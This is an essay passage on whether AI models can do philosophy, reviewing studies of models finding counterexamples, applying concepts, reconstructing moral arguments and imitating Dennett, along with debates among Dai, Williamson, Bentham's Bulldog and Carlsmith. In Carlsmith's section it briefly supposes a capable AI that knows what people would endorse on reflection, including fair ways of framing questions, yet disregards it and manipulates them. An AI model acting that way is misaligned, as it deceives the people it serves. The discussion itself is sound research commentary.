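Nobody has given LMCA to a comparison group of ordinary people either, so we don't know how people's scores on it relate to their scores on matrix puzzles or vocabulary tests, or how far an untrained person would fall below 85. One obstacle is time. The experts needed 5 to 15 minutes for each short critique, so a test with 50 critiques would take between four and twelve hours. A test with ten would fit into an afternoon, but its scores would be noisy enough to make the ability look separate from intelligence even if it wasn't.

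## Language models defining concepts and writing philosophy

A model that judges other people's arguments well, as LMCA requires, may still be bad at producing its own definitions, examples and arguments. Much of this work is conceptual analysis, which means trying to state exactly what it takes for something to count as knowledge or a promise, for example.

### Knowledge, Gettier and the barn

In conceptual analysis, somebody proposes a definition, somebody else describes a case that it gets wrong, and the first person repairs it. The best-known example is about knowledge:

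1. **Definition.** A person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they have good reason to believe it.
2. **Counterexample.** In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier imagined a man called Smith who has applied for a job. Smith has good evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was true and he had good reason for it, but he was right by luck, so he didn't know.
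3. **Repair.** The person must also not have reasoned from a false belief. This rules out Smith, who reasoned from the belief that Jones would get the job.
4. **New counterexample.** The man looking at the only real barn in an area full of fakes hasn't reasoned from anything false, but many philosophers say that he doesn't know it is a barn either.

A philosopher might next add the condition that the person could not easily have been wrong, or reject the barn case and say that the man does know.

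A counterexample works only if it fits the definition and people are confident that the definition gives the wrong result. A repair should also give some insight into the concept. Adding "except near fake barns" would deal with the last case without explaining anything.

### Models repairing their own definitions

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models test and revise definitions of 20 concepts. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model then gave a counterexample, another copy repaired the definition, and these steps repeated. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 did both jobs for ten rounds. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash alternated at random for 50 rounds.

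The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples without knowing which round each came from. They accepted 32 per cent on average, while Opus, acting as a judge, accepted 60 per cent of the same cases.

On average, Opus agreed with each person slightly more than the people agreed with each other (0.33 versus 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But in 96 of the 108 verdicts on which Opus and a person differed, Opus accepted the counterexample. Opus had written these counterexamples, so it may have judged them too leniently.

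One starting definition was that a game is an activity done for fun. The model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who is playing a game but not enjoying it, and everyone accepted this. A later counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it, citing psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage, but four of the five people said that make-believe without rules isn't a game. Those four may have been wrong, since people do talk about games of make-believe.

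In the long chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose only slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48 per cent to 9 per cent. Because accuracy had hardly changed, this fall doesn't suggest that the definitions had become harder to fault. By the end, the models were mostly revising definitions in response to cases that even a lenient judge rejected, often by adding to a list of special cases. Letting them see all the earlier rounds didn't help.

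The set-up partly explains this. The models had to produce a counterexample every round, whereas a philosopher who couldn't think of a good one would stop. Drucker and Mahowald also didn't ask people to play the game for 50 rounds, so we don't know whether people's definitions would have done any better. And some concepts may have no exact definition. Wittgenstein thought that games share only overlapping similarities, like members of a family, though the philosopher Bernard Suits later defended a definition of games.

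Opus did much better at the start, when it accepted 69 per cent of its own first counterexamples as valid. It is a lenient judge, so the true figure is probably lower, but models can evidently find some real flaws in simple definitions. They are worse at recognising when a definition no longer needs fixing.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A model that gives a good definition may still be unable to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

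They named this after Potemkin villages, fake façades with nothing behind them. Their argument starts from why exams work for people. Let f* be the correct way of deciding what falls under a concept, and f a particular person's way. A small set of questions S is a good test of understanding if, for everyone who might take it:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, a person who gets those few questions right understands the concept. They are enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. If models can go wrong in ways that people don't, they could get the same questions right without understanding the concept.

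The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. They then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The table shows how often they failed after giving a correct definition. (The published figures for recognising examples are twice as high, because they are scaled so that guessing counts as 100 per cent.)

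| Model | Recognising examples (% wrong) | Producing examples (% wrong) | Editing examples (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven models | 28 | 40 | 40 |

These error rates are high, but it is less clear that people would make fewer errors. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people make mistakes on the same tasks. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a long story about a marriage. Some of the literary errors may also reflect trouble with sound more than with concepts, since models learn about rhymes and syllables from written text.

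Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a new conversation, to say whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 per cent. They conclude that models have conflicting ideas of the same concept. But the other seven models contradicted themselves less than 10 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2 per cent of the time, yet it failed on more than half of the editing tasks. So inconsistency about what counts as an example can't explain most of its editing mistakes.

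All these models are now old, but newer ones showed a similar gap on the ARC puzzles described earlier, often solving a puzzle but failing at other uses of its rule. This is some evidence that the problem has persisted beyond the models of 2025, though ARC rules are very different from concepts like the sunk cost fallacy.

The gap between a model's definitions and its judgements about cases matters for deciding whether it has a concept, because a definition is the easiest part to memorise. The gap matters even more for conceptual analysis. People could reject the definition of a game as an activity done for fun because they could already tell that the unhappy poker player was playing one. Their grasp of the concept was better than their definition of it. A model whose definitions are better than its judgements may change a good definition to fit a bad judgement.

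### Reconstructing a moral argument

Philosophical work also involves stating an argument's premises and conclusion clearly. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (July 2026) tested this with arguments from three articles in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The model was given the premises and had to state the conclusion in some questions, and the reverse in others.

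Another model compared each answer with a reference answer and calculated an F1 score. This combines precision, the share of the model's statements that were right, with recall, the share of the reference statements that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models scored only between 0.39 and 0.51, partly because the scoring penalized extra conclusions. If an argument has one conclusion and a model lists it along with three others, the model's recall is 1 and its precision is 0.25, so it scores only 0.4. Models often gave three to six conclusions because the instructions told them to include every conclusion that the premises supported. They also lost marks for splitting one statement into two. If the reference answer was that deception and breaking promises are both wrong, a model that said so in two separate statements could score 0.

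When Kierans and colleagues told five newer models how many premises to give, the scores rose. Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions went from 0.51 to 0.66. With the instructions that suited each model best, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68 overall. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the answer format explains much of the low scores, but acknowledge that choosing the best instructions after seeing the results inflates the scores. With one improved set of instructions for all five, the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. Telling a model the number of premises also gives it a hint, because working out how many an argument needs is part of reconstructing it.

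The models found conclusions about as well, and sometimes better, when the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models already knew these famous arguments. The models may have known them, but this result doesn't show that, because a conclusion can also be worked out from the premises. One argument's premises are that if pleasure were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guaranteed it, and that refusing isn't irrational. Someone who has never heard of the machine can still conclude that pleasure isn't all that matters. Unpublished arguments would be a better test of whether models need to remember the answer. Nobody has measured how well people do on this test, so we can't say whether 0.68 is a good score.

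### Dennett or GPT-3

Early research on AI-written philosophy tested whether readers could tell it from philosophers' own writing. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and took the model's first four usable answers to each without picking the best. Readers then had to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

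Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected about 80 per cent, and guessing would give 20 per cent. If the experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise his answer, they recognised it about 39 per cent of the time, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.20 = 0.51.

This result was impressive for a model that is now very old, but the test only measured how closely the model's answers resembled Dennett's. The answers were short, the model had been trained on Dennett's own books, and nobody had to judge whether the answers were good. A brilliant answer that Dennett would never have given would have been easy to spot as a fake. Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not think the model had philosophical opinions. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of AI in research, still cites the test as a sign that models can convincingly replicate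 philosophical reasoning, but the test can't show that.

### Judging the work without knowing the author

A blind comparison of answers by experts would be more informative. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of this kind in law, led by Julian Nyarko. Sixteen law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that students might ask about contracts. According to the abstract on TaxProf Blog, they then judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons between human and AI answers, and preferred the AI answers about 75 per cent of the time. The professors flagged 12 per cent of their colleagues' answers as harmful, compared with 3.5 per cent of the AI answers.

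In law, as in philosophy, two opposing answers can both be good, so this is evidence that models can meet experts' standards on questions that have no single correct answer. But a tutor mostly explains existing law, and a short, clear explanation is very different from a new argument that has to withstand criticism.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar says that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and suggests asking one of the best models about any moral problem to see this. But anyone who tries this will be comparing a polished answer with their own idea of what an ordinary person would say, and will know which answer is the model's. Lazar also distinguishes recognising moral reasons from acting on them, and a good answer is evidence only of the first.

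*AI Philosophy Competition* announces a contest for AI-written philosophy essays, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entries were due by 31 October 2026, and results are due at the end of January. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) notes that many of the judges work in fairly technical areas, where models might be expected to do better.

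The contest should show how good the best AI-assisted essays are, but not how they compare with human ones, because every entry must be mainly AI-generated. The contest also allows some human guidance. If an entrant generates a hundred essays and submits the best, a person, not the model, has judged which is best. Entrants must explain their methods, which should help readers work out how much the person contributed.

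### Telling ability from imitation

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) describes a wide dispute over whether models succeed through humanlike abilities or shallow pattern matching. The two are hard to separate in philosophy because philosophers also learn by imitation. A student who reads Gettier and then invents a similar case about promises copies a pattern, but also has to understand what made the original work.

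One way to test whether a model follows a famous case or only recognises it is to change the case so that the famous answer is wrong. A tester could tell the story of the man and the barn in the usual words, but make all the other barns nearby real as well. There is then no reason to deny that he knows he is looking at a barn. A model that still answers that he doesn't know has recognised the story without following it. The tester should also include unchanged cases, so that a model can't do well just by always giving the unexpected answer.

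Using an invented concept would make it harder for a model to rely on memory. Suppose people on an imaginary island say that someone "vells" when they repay a favour by helping a third person. The tester describes several cases, including one in which a woman helps a stranger only because he pays her, and the islanders say she hasn't velled. The model then has to find a flaw in the definition "to vell is to help one person after receiving help from another". A good counterexample would be a man who has forgotten that anyone ever helped him and mends a neighbour's roof to impress her. This case can't have been in the model's training data, and the model has to infer from the islanders' verdict on the woman that the reason for helping matters.

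Success at this would be good evidence that a model can find counterexamples and not just repeat them. It wouldn't show that the model could handle the barn case, because nobody can simply decide what "know" means, as the tester does with "vell". For contested concepts, the best evidence would be new arguments from the model that philosophers with opposing views found worth answering when they didn't know who wrote them.

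## Whether philosophical skill arrives with general capability in AI

If philosophical reasoning is general intelligence applied to unusual questions, AI models should get better at it as their general ability improves, even without training for it. If it is a separate ability, a model could surpass the best scientists and still judge philosophical arguments badly. People concerned with AI safety have argued about this for years because they expect future systems to face questions about ethics and consciousness that no experiment can answer.

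### Dai and Williamson on philosophical method

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thinks philosophical skill may well lag behind general capability in AI. His main reason, quoted in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), is that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and the methods people use in the two don't look very similar. He would therefore find it suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both.

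In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai suggests that philosophy helps people deal with unfamiliar cases. Someone who asks whether insects deserve moral concern may notice that the question is unfamiliar and feel confused, instead of confidently applying an old rule. Dai contrasts this with machine-learning systems, which he thought extrapolated almost at random. That description was fairer in 2019 than it is now, because the best models can now work out the rules of a new game.

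Dai also suggests that philosophy may be a slow but completely general way of solving problems. In a passage headed *Philosophy as meta problem solving*, he says that because philosophy is slow, people have used it to find faster methods for science and mathematics, then used those methods on individual questions. If he is right, philosophy is close to what many psychologists hoped g would turn out to be, and people wouldn't need a separate ability for it. AI systems might still lack it if their training gave them only the fast methods, so philosophical skill could be separate in machines even if it isn't in people.

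The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is much more like other subjects than philosophers usually admit. In *Armchair Philosophy*, Williamson (2019) argues that a verdict on a thought experiment is just a judgement about what would be true if the scenario were real. People make such judgements whenever they choose between options, and they would choose badly if the judgements were unreliable. He sees no reason to think that philosophers' immediate verdicts use different mental mechanisms. If he is right, at least one typical philosophical task, judging thought experiments, requires no separate mental ability.

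Williamson compares the slower parts of philosophy to mathematics. Mathematicians prove theorems from first principles that they can't prove. In 1907 Bertrand Russell concluded that they accept these principles because their consequences seem true, much as physicists accept a law. Philosophers can defend a theory in the same way, by showing that a few simple principles explain many different facts. Where no simple principle holds without exception, they can build simplified models, as biologists do. For example, a biologist who wonders why so many species have two sexes can work out what would go wrong with three.

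In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*, Williamson says that nearly everything philosophers do is sometimes done in other subjects, although philosophers use elaborate imaginary cases much more. He makes no exception for removing confusions. Someone who says "you must mean either A or B" assumes there is no third meaning, which others can dispute. William James made this kind of assumption when he offered the campers two senses of "going round" the squirrel. Dissolving a question would then be ordinary theorising about what people mean.

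*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* infers that, on Williamson's view, AI systems that could do the natural and formal sciences could also do philosophy, though its author thinks Dai is more likely to be right. The inference is weaker than it looks, because on Williamson's view philosophy differs from the sciences only as much as they differ from each other, which is a great deal. His 2026 lecture *Is Philosophy a Science?* counts history as a science in the broad sense of a systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence, yet a brilliant mathematician can be a hopeless historian. So Williamson could be right about philosophy's place among the sciences even if AI systems learned philosophy much later than mathematics.

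### The missing formal ideal

According to a comment on the 2026 post, Dai challenges Williamson to explain why philosophy has no formal ideal comparable to Solomonoff induction in science or to logic and set theory in mathematics. Those ideals are themselves far from perfect.

Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is a recipe for predicting how a sequence of data will continue:

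1. Find every computer program that would print the data so far.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), with its length measured in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple programs count for much more.
3. Let the programs vote on what comes next, according to their weights.

Suppose the data are 0101010101. One program prints "01" forever. Another prints "01" five times and then only 1s, and is five bits longer because it specifies more. The first program therefore has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, the chance that the next digit is 0 would be 32/33, or 97 per cent.

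No computer can follow the recipe exactly, because there is no general way to tell which programs will eventually print the data. But the recipe defines an ideal, since its predictions become almost perfect in the long run if a program generates the data.

AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* is one attempt to formalise philosophy. It proposes to formalise the mental procedures by which people divide a subject into higher-level concepts. A good division would be compact and cover the whole subject. If this worked, philosophy would look like a difficult form of concept formation, which psychologists already place within fluid reasoning. So far it is a plan for a formal ideal, and it is hard to see how it would settle an argument about blame, because two philosophers could divide up human actions equally well by this standard and still disagree about which ones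 deserve blame.

Another candidate is reflective equilibrium, in which a philosopher adjusts general principles and verdicts about particular cases until they fit together. The philosopher gives the verdicts some weight but can abandon them if the principles are attractive enough. Nobody has found an agreed formula for weighing verdicts against principles, so reflective equilibrium remains only a description of what philosophers do.

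So nobody has met Dai's challenge. But Williamson could reply that the comparison with mathematics is unfair. Logic formalises the steps of a proof, and philosophers use the same logic. Mathematics is most like philosophy in the choice of first principles, which logic does not formalise. History has no formal ideal either, so philosophy is not the only subject without one.

The lack of a formal ideal may also matter less for AI than Dai suggests. Engineers have never been able to run Solomonoff induction, but they have built systems that predict text extremely well. It helped them more that they could check each prediction against the text that came next and adjust the system whenever it was wrong, millions of times, without a theory of how it should think. Philosophy has no such check, and I think this is a more serious problem for AI than the lack of a formal ideal.

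Dai's history also suggests that a formal ideal would still leave philosophical problems unsolved. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he recalls that when he was about 20, the weighting of programs used in Solomonoff induction seemed to him an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. He then ran into puzzles about how to assign probabilities when people can be copied or forget things, which turned out to be very hard to solve fully.

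### The argument from evolution

Some people expect philosophical skill to come with general capability in AI because it did in humans. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, points out that giving the right answer to Newcomb's problem did not help our ancestors have more children. Evolution favoured a general ability to reason because it was useful for other things, and people later used it for philosophy. Training an AI system to reason well in general might have the same result. Developers may even train systems directly to think clearly about important subjects, which evolution never directly selected for.

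The argument assumes that people are fairly good at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers today plausibly know, for instance, that average utilitarianism is wrong and that logical positivism, the view of Carnap's school, is false. But philosophers' lasting disagreements suggest that general reasoning has not taken people very far on many other questions.

A by-product of evolution can also need its own training. Evolution gave people hands that could grip tools, and those hands can play the piano, but nobody plays well without practice. Similarly, general intelligence might make philosophy possible without making anyone good at it. The argument also gives little evidence about whether the people or models best at mathematics will be the best at philosophy.

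Evolution is also very different from training. Humans evolved to deal with food, danger, children and each other, while companies train reasoning models mainly on problems with checkable answers, so these models might get a narrower kind of intelligence. But models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including most published philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to pick up many human intuitions from it, and notes that current models already agree that pointless intense pain is bad.

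He also doubts his own argument, because reasoning might only make a person's beliefs more coherent. Consider these three claims:

- Nobody deserves blame for what they could not have avoided.
- Physical law fixes everything people do, so nobody could ever have avoided what they did.
- Some people deserve blame.

The claims can't all be true. A perfect reasoner will see this and give up at least one, but logic doesn't determine which. One reasoner might give up the first claim and another the third, depending on what seemed more obvious to them at the start. Each could then work out the consequences perfectly and still disagree with the other. More intelligence would make both more consistent, but it wouldn't bring them closer to agreement.

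If this is the problem, it isn't evidence that philosophical reasoning is a separate ability, because the two reasoners reason equally well and differ only in their starting points. Bentham's Bulldog also considers a more hopeful possibility, that whatever makes a system accurate about checkable questions will also improve its starting points. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a very intelligent system might not make that mistake. He finds it hard to say which possibility is more likely. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

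If philosophical skill doesn't come by default, people might be able to build it up in stages. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophers could grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and that the improved systems could then grade the next generation. This only works if judges can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as a reader can see that a great philosopher's work is good without being able to write it. But a judge could also pass on its faults. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted almost twice as many of its own counterexamples as people did, and a system trained on such a judge's grades might learn to produce more bad counterexamples.

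### Choosing methods by their success on checkable questions

Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by Carl Shulman for getting philosophical answers from AI when there is no answer key to check them against. Developers would train several very capable AI systems to reason in different ways. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases, another might favour general principles, and a third might give more weight to simplicity. Developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would put philosophical questions to the system that did best and trust its answers.

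This can work only if the methods that succeed on checkable questions also tend to succeed on philosophical ones. Suppose developers try ten methods, and that the methods' success on each kind of question follows a bell curve. The best of ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations above average on the checkable questions. If r is the correlation between success on the two kinds of question, then on average:

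winner's advantage in philosophy = r × 1.54 standard deviations

With a correlation of 0.7, the winner would be about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average method at philosophy. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 0.3 standard deviations better. With no correlation, the developers would do no better than choosing at random, and with a negative correlation, they would choose a method that was worse than average.

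The correlation between general capability and philosophical skill could easily be low. A system that gives little weight to intuitions might do very well in physics, where experiments often overturn them. In ethics, people may have little except intuitions to start from, so the same system might have nothing to reason from. Bentham's Bulldog raises a similar worry, that success in subjects with checkable answers may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data.

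Nobody can measure this correlation directly, because that would require an answer key for philosophy. Researchers could at least test whether the method that works best in mathematics also works best in forecasting and history. If a different method worked best in each checkable subject, there would be little reason to expect any of those methods to be the best at philosophy. Researchers could also use once-philosophical questions that now have answers, such as the question about the simultaneity of distant events that Einstein settled, if they could keep the answers out of the training data.

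### Capability and disposition

A reader of Dai's 2023 post replied that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and Dai agreed that this was possible. If so, an AI system can be good at philosophy only by someone's standards. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith uses the standard of what people would accept after careful reflection. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

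Carlsmith thinks much of philosophy is about extending concepts to new cases. For example, people may have a good practical understanding of cruelty without knowing whether it applies to medical experiments on pigs. There may be no objectively right way to extend the concept, but people can still want an AI system to extend it as they would, rather than in an equally consistent but alien way.

An AI system needs both the capability to reason philosophically and the disposition to do so. Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently advanced systems will probably get the capability by default. They will know how people would extend their concepts, but they might not care. In his example about manipulation, a very capable system could predict how a person would react to every way of putting a question, so it would constantly have to decide which ways were fair. It might know exactly what people would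 think about this after years of reflection and still do something else.

Carlsmith's argument about capability may seem to bear more on whether philosophy is a separate ability than it does. He defends it partly by saying that a system better than people at everything would, by hypothesis, be better at philosophy too, but this would be true even if philosophy were an entirely separate ability. It is harder to say whether a system that is better than people at mathematics and programming, but not yet at everything, would also be better at philosophy. Carlsmith accepts that without special effort philosophical skill might arrive late, and that this could matter.

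His emphasis on disposition fits the Qwen experiment, in which a few hundred expert ratings seemed to draw out a skill the model already had. Qwen may also have learned the raters' conventions. Carlsmith's standard makes this kind of doubt harder to remove, because a system could meet the standard just by predicting what people would conclude, without being moved by their reasons.

Dai replied in the comments that Carlsmith had underestimated the difficulties. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and people disagree so much that a large part of human philosophy must be wrong. An AI system could write like a philosopher, and so look competent, while missing something important. Dai fears that people might discover this only after AI systems have overtaken them in most other areas, when it is too late to stop.

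### The general factor among models

Test scores provide some evidence on whether AI abilities grow together. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then compared how they ranked the same models. The typical correlation was 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (The description of the method gives these two figures the other way round, but the summary says that correlations were nearly as high across categories as within them, which fits only this order.)

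Human abilities look more divided than those of the models. Among the Scottish adults in the table near the start, two verbal tests or two spatial tests correlated at 0.63 on average, while a verbal test and a spatial test correlated at 0.41. The difference is 0.22, compared with 0.11 for the models. This fits the earlier factor analyses of language models, which found a stronger general factor than researchers usually find in people.

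But some of the correlations rest on very few models. Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would correlate at 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time. Epoch AI also found that its overall capabilities index correlated at 0.90 with the typical benchmark, though at only 0.46 with one of them. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks.

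Release date is a bigger problem, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. The models with scores on METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, range from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Age has the same effect in people. Among children aged 4 to 16, vocabulary and shoe size will correlate strongly even though they don't depend on one ability, so psychologists compare children of the same age.

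The standard way to control for release date is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would be related among models released at the same time:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xd × r_yd) / √((1 − r_xd²)(1 − r_yd²))

Here r_xy is the correlation between the two benchmarks, and r_xd and r_yd are their correlations with release date. If every benchmark correlated 0.80 with date, the correlation of 0.79 within categories would fall to 0.42 and the correlation of 0.68 between categories would fall to 0.11, suggesting fairly separate abilities. If the correlations with date were only 0.60, the figures would fall to 0.67 and 0.50, and a strong general factor would remain. Epoch AI did not publish a control for release date, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

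The amount of computing power used in training has a similar effect, because larger models tend to learn more of everything. But controlling for date or computing power could also remove too much. Later and larger models may do better at most tests because they are more intelligent in general, just as older children reason better than younger ones. Researchers can use such a control to test whether models of the same age and size differ along a single dimension, but not to predict whether philosophical skill will keep rising as models improve, because that depends on the trend the control removes.

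Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen along with general capability, as the default view predicts, but separate abilities would also rise together if companies worked on all of them at once. A better test would be whether, among models of similar age and size, scores on LMCA, the collection of expert-rated arguments, correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of argument than with scores on mathematics and coding. None of Epoch AI's categories was for tests of argument.

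### Skills with cheap feedback

The best models are close to perfect on some tasks with checkable answers but further from the ceiling on arguments. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of coloured-grid puzzles, but 73.6 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, where the ceiling is about 91. Within the index, the best models are also closest to the ceiling on the decision theory questions, which have answer keys.

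These gaps are weak evidence of separate abilities. LMCA scores are based on correlation with experts' ratings, while ARC-AGI-1 scores are percentages of correct answers, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to do equally well on both. A single ability can also produce a high score on an easy test and a low one on a hard test. Opus 5 scored only 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although those games have definite rules and goals.

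A gap can also come from how much time feedback takes. A computer can check a sum or run a program instantly, so a company can let a model attempt millions of problems and reinforce whatever works. Experts took 5 to 15 minutes to rate each of the 343 critiques used to train Qwen, or 29 to 86 hours in total. Carlsmith notes that even forecasting has an advantage over philosophy, because people can eventually grade a forecast against what happened, which they can't do with a philosophical claim.

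The Qwen experiment suggests that feedback explains a good deal of the gap. A few dozen hours of expert work brought a fairly weak model about halfway to Claude Opus 4.8. So little training would probably not have helped so much if models had lacked some special philosophical ability. Dai could answer that Qwen's other training wasn't enough without philosophical feedback. But models also need specific feedback to learn many skills that nobody considers separate abilities, such as following a particular newspaper's house style.

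To make the comparison fairer, researchers could train one copy of a model on a few hundred expert-rated arguments and another on the same number of mathematical solutions, adding enough random error to the mathematics marks to make them as unreliable as the experts' ratings. They would then test both copies on new arguments and new mathematics. If each copy improved only at what it had practised, the two skills would be at least partly separate in that model. If practising either skill improved both, the present gap would mostly reflect how companies allocate training.

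Other subjects that lack quick, reliable marking, such as business strategy and literary criticism, could help too. Few people think that these need a special philosophical ability, so if models were as far behind experts in them as in philosophy, the lack of quick, reliable feedback would be the simplest explanation. The law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' about 75 per cent of the time, which is a small sign that models can do well without an answer key. But explaining contract law to students is easier to learn from existing text than producing a new argument about free will.
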